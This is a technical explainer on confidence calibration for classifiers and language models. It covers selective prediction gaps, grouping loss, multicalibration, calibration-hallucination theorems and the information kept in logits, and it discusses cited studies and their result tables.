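- $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the unavoidable noise among the accepted inputs. If a blurred photograph shows a wolf with 70% probability and a husky otherwise, even the best guess is wrong 30% of the time.
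- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the additional error from a model that doesn't always choose the most probable class. A larger or better-trained model can reduce it.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 60% chance on the rest. At 50% coverage, the best ordering achieves 90% accuracy. A score that can't distinguish the two halves achieves 75%, so the ranking error is 0.15.
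- $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ allows for chance variation in a finite test set. It shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$ collects practical problems, such as incomplete training, inputs that differ from the training data, ties, and imprecise thresholds. If an engineer uses 400 examples to set a threshold for 80% coverage, the true coverage will typically be about two percentage points off.

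A strictly increasing correction leaves the ranking error unchanged, because the system still accepts the same inputs. Rabanser and Papernot state that such a correction reduces $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$. But as they describe it, this term depends only on the predicted classes and the accepted inputs, and the correction changes neither. They also list isotonic regression and histogram binning among the corrections that leave the gap unchanged, although both create ties between confidence scores. Later in the paper, they advise against histogram binning because of these ties.

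Rabanser and Papernot's formula for $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ also doesn't match their description of it. In a two-class problem, the formula averages the difference between the chance that the model is right and the chance that the label is 1. A correct prediction of class 0 on a noise-free input then counts as the largest possible error. If we use the description instead, the bound holds, but it doesn't divide the gap into separate parts, because a wrong answer with high confidence can count both as a limitation of the model and as a ranking error. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact and that the gap is hard to attribute to any one of them.

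### What reduces the gap in practice

Rabanser and Papernot compared four sources of confidence on CIFAR-100. The first was the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network, and the second was the same probability after temperature scaling. The third was self-adaptive training, which replaces uncertain labels during training and adds an extra class for abstaining. The fourth was an ensemble of five networks with different random starting points, whose predictions they averaged. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the work, gives these results, averaged over five runs:

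| Network | Measure | Softmax | Temperature | Self-adaptive | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| | Excess AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| | Excess AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| | Excess AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |

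On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but almost none of the gap. Self-adaptive training left the same network badly calibrated (ECE 0.116) but ranked its answers slightly better than temperature scaling did. With 100 classes, temperature scaling can reorder the images by confidence, but the excess AURC never changed by more than 0.001. Either few pairs of right and wrong answers swapped order, or the helpful and harmful swaps roughly cancelled out.

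The ensembles reduced the gap by 16% to 24%, at the cost of training and running five networks. Some of this may be due to higher accuracy and not to a better ordering. Excess AURC adjusts for accuracy only by subtracting the best possible result, so it still tends to be smaller for a more accurate model. A random ordering shows this clearly. Its accuracy is $a$ at every coverage, so its excess AURC is

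$$\int_0^1 \bigl(\text{acc}^*(c) - a\bigr)\,dc = -a\ln a$$

For a model that is right 60% of the time, this is 0.31, and at 90% it is 0.09, although both orderings are worthless.

The same effect appears in Rabanser and Papernot's preliminary tests on language models. They ran the instruction-tuned 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU. The confidence score was the maximum softmax probability of the first answer token. The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracies and the formula above.

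| Test and model | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess AURC of a random order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge, 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| MMLU, 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| MMLU, 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

The larger model has a smaller gap in absolute terms, which supports Rabanser and Papernot's conclusion that greater capacity reduces the gap. But its higher accuracy alone would produce a gap of about that size. Measured against a random order, the larger model's ranking was no better than the smaller model's.

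They also split the MMLU questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random ordering scores at most 0.368, the maximum of $-a\ln a$, so on the noisiest quarter the confidence score did little better than chance, if at all. Low agreement may reflect difficulty as well as ambiguity, so the split doesn't isolate unavoidable noise.

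In the last of these tests, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the 4-billion-parameter model but left its gap unchanged, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. These tests cover one family of models and only multiple-choice questions. Platt scaling on freely written answers needs no experiment, because the proof already shows that it cannot change the ranking.

### Can calibration make error detection worse?

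*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for finding errors. Other researchers have reported that temperature scaling helps slightly. These results mostly concern different methods, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Zhu and colleagues focused on methods that change how a network trains. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. They also tested Mixup, which blends training examples. The table shows AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

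| Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Focal loss | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.907 | 0.819 |
| WideResNet | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.853 |
| DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.923 | 0.845 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.913 | 0.860 |

All three methods lowered AUROC on every network, and label smoothing lowered it by far the most. Yet calibration improved; on ResNet-110, ECE fell from 4.14% to 2.97% with Mixup and to 1.60% with focal loss. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods often reduce overconfidence only by bringing average confidence closer to accuracy, while the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap more than before.

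How much harm Mixup does depends on the measure. Zhu and colleagues also set a threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers and counted how many errors passed it. On ResNet-110, 45% of errors passed after ordinary training and 41% after Mixup, and Mixup did at least slightly better on the other three networks. On CIFAR-100, Mixup gave WideResNet a worse excess AURC (0.0320 against 0.0302) but a better AURC (0.0505 against 0.0520), because the network made fewer errors. Someone choosing between the two for selective prediction might reasonably prefer the Mixup network despite its worse ranking.

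None of this contradicts the proof that an increasing correction preserves the order. A network trained with label smoothing has different weights, hidden states and logits from one trained normally, so its scores are not a function of the other network's scores, and the ranking can get better or worse. Zhu and colleagues propose a training method that steers the weights toward "flat minima", where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They report that the method lowers confidence in wrong answers while keeping it high for right ones, which improves both calibration and error detection.

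Zhu and colleagues also count temperature scaling among the methods they call "more of a hindrance than a help", although elsewhere they say only that it can't improve error detection. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), makes the same complaint about several methods applied after training. The complaint can't be true of strictly increasing corrections of a confidence score, but it can be true of corrections that create ties or reorder inputs, as temperature scaling can with three or more classes. According to Rabanser and Papernot, Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) found that histogram binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration consistently lowered AUROC. A correction must reorder answers to improve their ranking, but reordering doesn't guarantee an improvement. Rabanser's thesis had recommended Dirichlet calibration and a form of binning because they can change the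 order, but the later paper advises against them.

In contrast, Rabanser and Papernot cite Galil and colleagues (2023) and Cattelan and Silva (2023) as finding that temperature scaling slightly improves AUROC. Galil and colleagues studied ImageNet classifiers, which choose among 1,000 classes, so two inputs with similar top probabilities can have the rest of their probability spread very differently across the other classes. This gives temperature scaling more opportunities to swap the order of two inputs ranked by confidence than it has on CIFAR-10, whereas with two classes it could not swap any.

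The choice of measure could also explain why one study finds a small gain and another finds none. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one right and one wrong answer, while AURC gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, because an error in fifth place raises the error rate at every coverage level that includes the fifth answer. Swapping right and wrong answers further down the ranking can therefore raise AUROC while hardly changing AURC.

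An engineer who wants to use the reordering on purpose can handle ranking and calibration separately. They can first choose the $T$ that gives the lowest AURC on labelled examples, even if the resulting probabilities are badly calibrated. They can then fit Platt's curve to the new top probabilities, using whether each answer was correct as the label. As long as the slope is positive, this second step corrects the confidence without changing the order. The benefit is limited to how much a single temperature can improve the ranking. On CIFAR-100 it made almost no difference, though the temperature there was fitted for calibration, not AURC.

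## What can a calibrated score hide about individual answers?

Answers with a calibrated score of 0.80 can include some that are almost certainly right and others that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Correcting the score doesn't separate them. Proper scoring rules let us measure how much variation the score hides.

### Three parts of the loss

Let $S$ be an answer's confidence score and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let $C$ be the share of correct answers among all answers with score $S$, and let $Q$ be the chance that this particular answer is correct, given everything about the question and the answer. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decomposition that Kull and Flach published in 2015. For the Brier score it is

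$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Calibration loss measures how far scores are from the accuracy of the answers that receive them. Grouping loss measures how much the chance of being right varies among answers with the same score. Irreducible loss is the uncertainty that would remain even if every score equalled $Q$.

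The formula follows from writing $S-Y$ as $(S-C)+(C-Q)+(Q-Y)$ and squaring it. The cross terms average to zero because $Q$ averages to $C$ among answers with the same score, and $Y$ averages to $Q$ among answers with the same features. Log-loss splits the same way, with Kullback–Leibler divergences in place of squared differences.

Consider 1,000 answers that all have a score of 0.80. Half are arithmetic answers, of which 98% are correct, and half are legal citations, of which 62% are correct. Overall, 80% are correct, so the calibration loss is zero. If every answer of a given type has the same chance of being right, the other two terms are

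$$\text{grouping loss} = 0.5(0.80-0.98)^2 + 0.5(0.80-0.62)^2 = 0.0324$$

$$\text{irreducible loss} = 0.5(0.98 \times 0.02) + 0.5(0.62 \times 0.38) = 0.1276$$

They add up to a Brier score of 0.16. The table compares this with two other ways of scoring the same answers.

| Score given to each answer | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for all | 0.0100 | 0.0324 | 0.1276 | 0.1700 |
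| 0.80 for all | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.1276 | 0.1600 |
| 0.98 for arithmetic, 0.62 for citations | 0 | 0 | 0.1276 | 0.1276 |

Platt scaling can lower the scores from 0.90 to 0.80, but it can't produce the scores in the last row, because that requires knowing which answers are citations. A system that answers only half the questions gets about 20% wrong if every answer has the same score, because it has to pick the questions at random. With the scores in the last row, it can answer only the arithmetic questions and get 2% wrong.

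The refinement error is the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss. For the Brier score, it equals the average of $C(1-C)$, which anyone with enough labelled answers can estimate. Separating the two losses is harder because it requires $Q$.

Berta and colleagues state the rule for any correction $g$ applied to the output of a model $f$:

$$\text{Refinement}(g \circ f) \ge \text{Refinement}(f)$$

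The two sides are equal if $g$ is invertible, meaning it never gives two different outputs the same corrected value. We can then recover the original output from the corrected one, so the correction loses no information. If $g$ merges outputs, Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that grouping loss rises by the variance of $C$ among the merged answers. For example, merging two groups of equal size, one with 96% of answers correct and the other with 84%, adds $0.06^2$, or 0.0036. The irreducible loss stays the same because it depends only on $Q$.

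The most extreme merger, which gives every answer the overall accuracy as its score, makes the refinement error as large as it can be.

Platt scaling with a nonzero slope is invertible, so it doesn't change the refinement error of a single score. Temperature scaling is also invertible on the full list of class probabilities. But with three or more classes, it can change how answers rank by their top probability, so the refinement error of that probability alone can rise or fall slightly.

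### Measuring grouping loss without knowing the true chances

Perez-Lebel and colleagues showed how to compute a lower bound on grouping loss without knowing $Q$. They split the answers that share a score into regions and compare the accuracy of each region. If answers with a score of 0.70 are right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another of equal size, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01. The bound ignores variation within each region. In the earlier example, splitting the answers by type recovers the full grouping loss of 0.0324, while splitting them by whether the question has an even number of words would probably recover almost none of it. A bound near zero may therefore mean only that the split was poor.

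Chance differences in accuracy between small regions can look like grouping loss. Suppose 100 answers each have an 80% chance of being right, and we divide them at random into 20 regions of five. The measured variance in accuracy between regions would average about 0.030, although the true grouping loss is zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this chance variation. They also correct for grouping similar scores together, since answers with scores of 0.81 and 0.86 can differ in accuracy without any fault in the scores.

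They chose the regions by training a decision tree on the network's last hidden state, using half of the data, and then measured each region's accuracy on the other half. They tested BART, a language model that judged whether a question belonged to a given topic, and image classifiers trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The table shows some of their results before and after isotonic regression.

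| Model and test | Accuracy | Calibration loss, before → after | Grouping loss bound, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary ImageNet | 82.1% | 0.028 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 → 0.000 | 0.036 → 0.039 |
| ViT B-16, ImageNet-R | 30.1% | 0.044 → 0.000 | 0.019 → 0.021 |
| BART, topics used in training | 88.2% | 0.026 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
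| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 → 0.000 | 0.015 → 0.015 |

Isotonic regression removed nearly all the calibration loss but hardly changed the bound on grouping loss. On ImageNet-R, the recalibrated ConvNeXt was still strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. The type of picture explains some of this difference, since at similar confidence the networks were more accurate than average on sketches and less accurate on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos.

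The method found little or no grouping loss on data that resembled the training data. This is encouraging for systems used under familiar conditions, but a lower bound can't show that the loss is absent. The bounds are also hard to compare between networks. ConvNeXt's higher bound on ImageNet-R could mean that its scores hide more variation than ViT's, or that the tree found better regions in ConvNeXt's hidden states.

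### Hidden groups in language models

In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied this method to written answers. They generated about 29,000 questions from a knowledge base about when people were born, who founded companies and who composed pieces of music. They took confidence either from a probability the model stated or from SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether repeated answers contradict each other.

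On 5,000 questions about birth dates, Mistral-7B's SelfCheckGPT scores were close to calibrated overall. Calibration was satisfactory for questions about American and French people but very poor for almost all groups of Indian and Chinese people. Scores tended to be more overconfident for answers about less famous people.

The measured grouping loss on birth dates was nevertheless only about 0.002. The bound may have missed some variation, but a small average can also hide a large error in a small group. If 2% of the answers with a score of 0.80 come from a group with 40% accuracy, that group adds only about 0.003 to the grouping loss. A company that looks only at the average could miss a problem that affects nearly every answer about that group.

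Chen and colleagues compared isotonic regression with a correction that also uses the question. For this correction, they used a decision tree to sort questions into eight groups by the model's top-layer representation, then fitted a separate isotonic curve to each group. These are the results for questions about composers. The Brier scores count both outcomes, "correct" and "wrong", so they can reach 2.

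| Model and score | Correction | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT | None | 0.587 | 0.256 | 0.047 |
| | One curve | 0.339 | 0.002 | 0.088 |
| | One curve per group | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B, stated confidence | None | 1.285 | 0.947 | 0.096 |
| | One curve | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.091 |
| | One curve per group | 0.266 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

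A single curve accounted for most of the improvement in the Brier score because both models were very overconfident. For LLaMA, however, it nearly doubled the bound on grouping loss. Isotonic regression can raise grouping loss by merging scores, but the bound also depends on how the scores fall into bins and which regions the tree selects, so the true increase may be smaller. Separate curves then removed most of the measured grouping loss.

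The benefit of separate curves depended on the questions. For questions about birth dates, they lowered the Brier score for Mistral's SelfCheckGPT scores only from 0.1025 to 0.1021. Chen and colleagues also found no advantage on open-ended tasks, including medical questions and TruthfulQA.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for such groups in 12 base models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the medical test MedMCQA) and HH-RLHF, where the model predicts which of two responses people preferred. Their aim was to estimate the average difference between correctness and confidence near each input $x$:

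$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y - S \mid X = x]$$

A negative $\delta$ means overconfidence and a positive one means underconfidence. A single answer gives a poor estimate of $\delta$, because the difference between outcome and score is 0.2 for a correct answer scored 0.8 and −0.8 for a wrong one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar averaged these differences over similar inputs. They trained a small network to place inputs close together when the model's confidence was wrong in the same direction, so that opposite errors would not cancel. They also penalised neighbourhoods with too few examples, to prevent the network from isolating each training example and memorising whether its answer was right.

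They then sorted the test questions, without using the test answers, into an overconfident group (estimated $\delta$ below −0.05), an underconfident group (above 0.05), and a well-calibrated remainder. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worse of the overconfident and underconfident groups was at least 0.06 higher than the error over all questions. In those 18 cases, the worse group contained 41% of the test questions on average.

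Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both reduced the overall calibration error, but their effects within the groups were less consistent. They often worsened calibration on questions where the model had been well calibrated. A correction based on the estimated $\delta$ reduced the error in both miscalibrated groups without worsening calibration in the others. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst group was largest when $\delta$ varied most between inputs.

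The higher error in one group could occur without grouping loss. If a model is overconfident only at high scores, an "overconfident" group may consist mostly of high-scoring answers, and isotonic regression can correct their scores. The errors that remain after isotonic regression are better evidence that the score hides differences between questions. Even that comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the same estimate of $\delta$ defines both the groups and the correction. The study also leaves out post-trained models, which most people use.

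### Calibrating within chosen groups

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each of several chosen groups as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018. For each group $G$ and each score $p$, the condition is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = p,\; X \in G) = p$$

Groups may overlap, so one question can belong to both "mathematics" and "needs high-school knowledge". The condition is stricter than requiring average confidence to equal accuracy in each group. If half the mathematics answers have a score of 0.9 and 80% of them are correct, and the other half have a score of 0.6 and 70% of them are correct, confidence and accuracy both average 0.75 even though neither score is calibrated within the group.

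Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the idea to language models. The basic algorithm rounds scores to a grid and then repeats three steps:

1. For every combination of group and score, compare the score with the accuracy.
2. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of the answers.
3. Shift the scores in that combination to close the gap.

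Shifting the scores in one group can disturb the calibration of an overlapping group, so the algorithm may have to adjust the same group several times. But each shift lowers the squared error, which can't fall forever, so the process must end. In the example with 1,000 answers, raising the arithmetic scores by 0.18 and lowering the citation scores by 0.18 reduces the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1276.

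Engineers must choose the groups, and a group helps only if its accuracy differs from that of other answers with the same score. Detommaso and colleagues formed groups by clustering the prompts' numerical representations, or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions such as whether a prompt was ambiguous. The system must also be able to assign every new question to its groups.

Calibrating scores within many groups requires many labelled answers. Twenty groups and 10 score levels make 200 combinations. If accuracy is about 80%, estimating it with a standard error of five percentage points takes 64 answers per combination, or 12,800 in total if the groups don't overlap and the answers are evenly spread. With fewer answers, the algorithm fits noise. Detommaso and colleagues reduced this problem by correcting wider ranges of scores, replacing fixed shifts with a curve like Platt's, and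 stopping when the error on separate validation data no longer fell.

The experiments covered four models and six question-answering datasets, with P(True) as the starting score. The table shows the Brier score averaged over the four models. "Plain scaling" is a two-parameter curve like Platt's, fitted by minimizing squared error without using groups.

| Dataset | No correction | Plain scaling | Basic multicalibration | Modified multicalibration |
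|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

Basic multicalibration did worse than plain scaling on every dataset. The modified version matched or beat plain scaling, but never by more than about 0.004, so nearly all the improvement came from correcting general miscalibration. The chosen clusters may not have separated easy questions from hard ones well. When Detommaso and colleagues formed groups from yes-or-no questions instead, the modified method had a lower calibration error than plain scaling on all 16 MMLU topics, though most of these gains were also small.

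Multicalibration guarantees nothing about differences within a group. A score calibrated for "legal citations" can still lump famous Supreme Court cases together with obscure local rulings. Adding a group for each type of court would help, but each new group needs its own labelled examples.

### Why nobody can check the probability of a single answer

We can test a probability only by collecting other cases that we regard as similar, so making the groups ever smaller doesn't give a verifiable probability for each answer. Suppose a model writes that a little-known composer was born in 1931. Checking the date shows only whether the statement is right, and a right answer is consistent with a score of 0.62 or 0.98.

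Detommaso and colleagues give two reasons why a system generally can't learn the true probability that each answer is correct. Once the question and answer are fixed, the answer may already be either right or wrong, so its probability is 0 or 1. Learning these probabilities without further assumptions would also require a label for every possible question-answer pair.

The split between grouping loss and irreducible loss therefore depends on what we count as known about an answer. In the example with 1,000 answers, we assumed that every legal citation had a 62% chance of being right. If we instead treat each answer's correctness as already settled, $Q$ is always 0 or 1. The Brier score is still 0.16, but all of it is grouping loss. Someone who could look up every answer would have no uncertainty left, but neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling could supply that information.

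Repetition makes some uncertainty measurable. If several doctors label the same scan, their disagreement gives an estimate of how ambiguous it is. Having a language model answer the same question many times can similarly show roughly how often it is right. But that success rate applies to the question, and each individual answer is still either true or false.

### Must a calibrated model make false statements?

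The decomposition shows that a perfectly calibrated model can still give false answers. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala made the stronger claim that we should expect a calibrated base model to produce false statements about certain kinds of facts, even if its training data contains no errors.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as an unknown person's birthday, which a model can't work out from general patterns. Suppose the training data contains a million true statements of such facts, and 200,000 of them appear exactly once. The next statement drawn from the same source then has about a 20% chance of being a fact absent from the training data, according to the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method. The estimate uses the number of facts seen once because a source that often produces facts only once probably has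 many more that have not appeared yet.

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if statements that it generates with a given probability are, on average, equally common in real text. Such a model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in the training data. It has no way to tell which of these are true. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements. The result, leaving out small terms, is

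$$\text{rate of false statements} \gtrsim \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration}$$

A model that only repeated its training data would make no false statements. But if the facts in that data make up only 80% of real text, the model would still give them 100% of its probability, so it would be miscalibrated by 20 percentage points. That miscalibration reduces the lower bound on its rate of false statements to zero.

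In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument to cover answers to prompts. They turned a language model into a classifier that labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If no such classifier can reliably tell valid responses from errors, a calibrated model must sometimes generate errors.

The theorem holds under its assumptions, but "calibrated" means something different there than it does for confidence scores. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If it has to name a date, it will be wrong 99.7% of the time. But its confidence in that date is about 0.003, which is correct, and even a low threshold would stop the answer from reaching the user. The theorem doesn't require any false statement to have a high confidence score.

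A system can therefore avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The bound applies to models that reproduce the distribution of their training text, which this system does not do.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to current products. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in base models, which loosely supports the assumption, but their measurements concerned agreement among answers to a question rather than the frequency of facts in text. Post-trained models are often miscalibrated, and the bound weakens as miscalibration grows, but a miscalibrated model can still make just as many false statements. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that always chooses the most probable answer, though such a system would still be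 wrong about nearly every unknown birthday.

The argument also doesn't cover all false statements. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, and references to well-known books and articles usually appear in the training data more than once. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors in either. False citations of well-known court cases, for instance, must have another cause, such as limits in what the model learned.

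## What is lost between hidden states and a confidence score?

Computing a confidence score reduces the thousands of numbers in a hidden state to one. Most of this reduction happens before Platt scaling or temperature scaling is applied, and neither method can undo it. Image classifiers and language models lose different amounts of information at each step.

### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write it as

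$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$ and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy that remains once we know $X$. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, 98% of the arithmetic answers and 62% of the legal citations were right. If we know only that 80% of all the answers are right, our uncertainty about each one is 0.72 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing the type of answer lowers this to 0.55 bits on average, so the type carries 0.17 bits of information about correctness. A score of 0.80 on every answer carries none.

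The data-processing inequality says that for any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Processing $X$ can preserve or lose information about $Y$, but it can't add any. A confidence score comes from a chain of such functions:

hidden states → final hidden state → logits → probabilities → one score → calibrated score

The calibrated score is computed from the logits, and the logits from the hidden states, so neither can carry more information about correctness than its input. If a step is invertible, it preserves all of that information. The refinement inequality applies the same limit to the last step alone.

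The data processing inequality holds only if each step uses nothing but the output of the step before. Agreement among 50 sampled answers is outside this chain because the model runs again for each sample and produces new hidden states. This agreement can therefore carry information that the logits of the original answer lack.

### Directions that don't affect the logits

Suppose an image classifier has ten classes and a final hidden state of 512 numbers, called features. Its output matrix $W$ has ten rows and 512 columns, so the logits can depend on at most ten independent combinations of the features. The features can change in at least 502 other independent directions, which span the null space of $W$, without changing any logit.

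A smaller case has two classes and three features:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden states (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5, 40) both give logits of 2 and 1. Any correction that uses only the logits therefore gives both states the same confidence score, even if the third feature perfectly predicts errors.

But the number of missing directions doesn't show whether they contain anything useful. An early test comes from research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied BiT, a convolutional network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. BiT has more than 1,500 final features, so at least 500 directions don't affect its logits.

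A method called NuSA divides the length of the part of the feature vector that affects the logits by the length of the whole vector. A low ratio suggests an unfamiliar image. On Texture, a set of photographs of surfaces and patterns, NuSA separated unfamiliar images from ImageNet images with an AUROC of 95.5%. The best method that used only logits or probabilities reached 86.9%.

Wang and colleagues also tested a residual score, which measures how far an image's features lie outside the main directions of variation in the training features. Their own method, ViM, multiplies the residual by a constant and uses the result as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class. They chose the constant so that this logit and the largest ordinary logit have the same average on training images. The ViM score is the extra class's probability after softmax. The table shows AUROC in per cent for detecting four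 kinds of unfamiliar image.

| Score | Texture | ImageNet-O (chosen to fool detectors) | OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | iNaturalist (plants and animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 79.8 | 57.1 | 84.2 | 87.9 |
| Largest logit | 81.7 | 63.0 | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| Whole list of probabilities | 86.9 | 65.7 | 89.0 | 93.0 |
| Residual of the features | 97.7 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 76.8 |
| ViM (residual and logits) | 98.9 | 83.9 | 91.5 | 89.3 |

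The third score compares an image's whole list of probabilities with the typical list for each class. It beat the largest probability on all four sets, so keeping only the maximum discards useful information. The residual did much better than both on Texture and ImageNet-O. But the residual does not measure which class an image resembles, and it was the worst of the five scores on the other two sets.

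The residual measures more than the null space, because some directions that vary little in the training data can still affect the logits. One vision transformer has fewer features than classes, so its output matrix need not have a null space. With this model, ViM still scored 95.3% on Texture, compared with 93.4% for the best score based on logits or probabilities. At least part of ViM's advantage can therefore come from information in the full list of logits that the usual scores do not use.

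Detecting unfamiliar images is also different from detecting wrong answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on small images. Simple scores based on probabilities were best at finding errors on familiar kinds of images for both types of network. Scores based on features became competitive when the images differed from the training data, and on the convolutional networks they did best when the difference was large.

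The information missing from the logits may therefore matter most for unfamiliar inputs. But the feature scores in this comparison use distances and other geometric measures, and are not trained on labelled errors. A classifier trained on labelled errors might find a signal in the features that these scores miss.

### The final layer of a language model

A language model with 4,096 numbers in its final hidden state and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has an output matrix $W$ with 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns. If no column is a weighted sum of the others, $W$ has full column rank, and two different final hidden states always produce different logits.

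Take the toy model's hidden state from the first section, (1.0, 0.5), and suppose there are three tokens whose rows in $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With no offsets, the logits are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5. The first two logits are the hidden state itself. For any matrix with full column rank, the general formula is

$$h = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top (z - b)$$

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) describe the same fact geometrically. If a model's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, its logits lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions, however large its vocabulary. They assume full rank, so the subspace has exactly 4,096 dimensions.

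Softmax then removes only a constant added to every logit, so the probabilities still determine the differences between logits. In the toy example, the third logit minus the first is 0.5, which is the second hidden number. The first logit minus the second is also 0.5, so the first hidden number must be 1.0. Softmax leaves the probabilities unchanged after a change in the hidden state only if that change raises or lowers every logit by the same amount, and at most one direction can do this.

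A linear probe, which estimates correctness from a weighted sum of hidden numbers, would therefore need no access to the final hidden state if it had all the logits. Any weighted sum $w^\top h$ equals

$$w^\top (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top (z - b)$$

which is a weighted sum of logits plus a constant. So the common claim that logits discard the structure in hidden states is wrong for this step, as long as $W$ has full column rank and the engineer has the complete list of logits.

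The "softmax bottleneck" limits which probabilities a model can produce, but it doesn't prevent us from recovering the hidden state from them. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) considers a table of the true log-probabilities of every token in every context. If the rank of this table exceeds the number of hidden dimensions by more than one, the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context.

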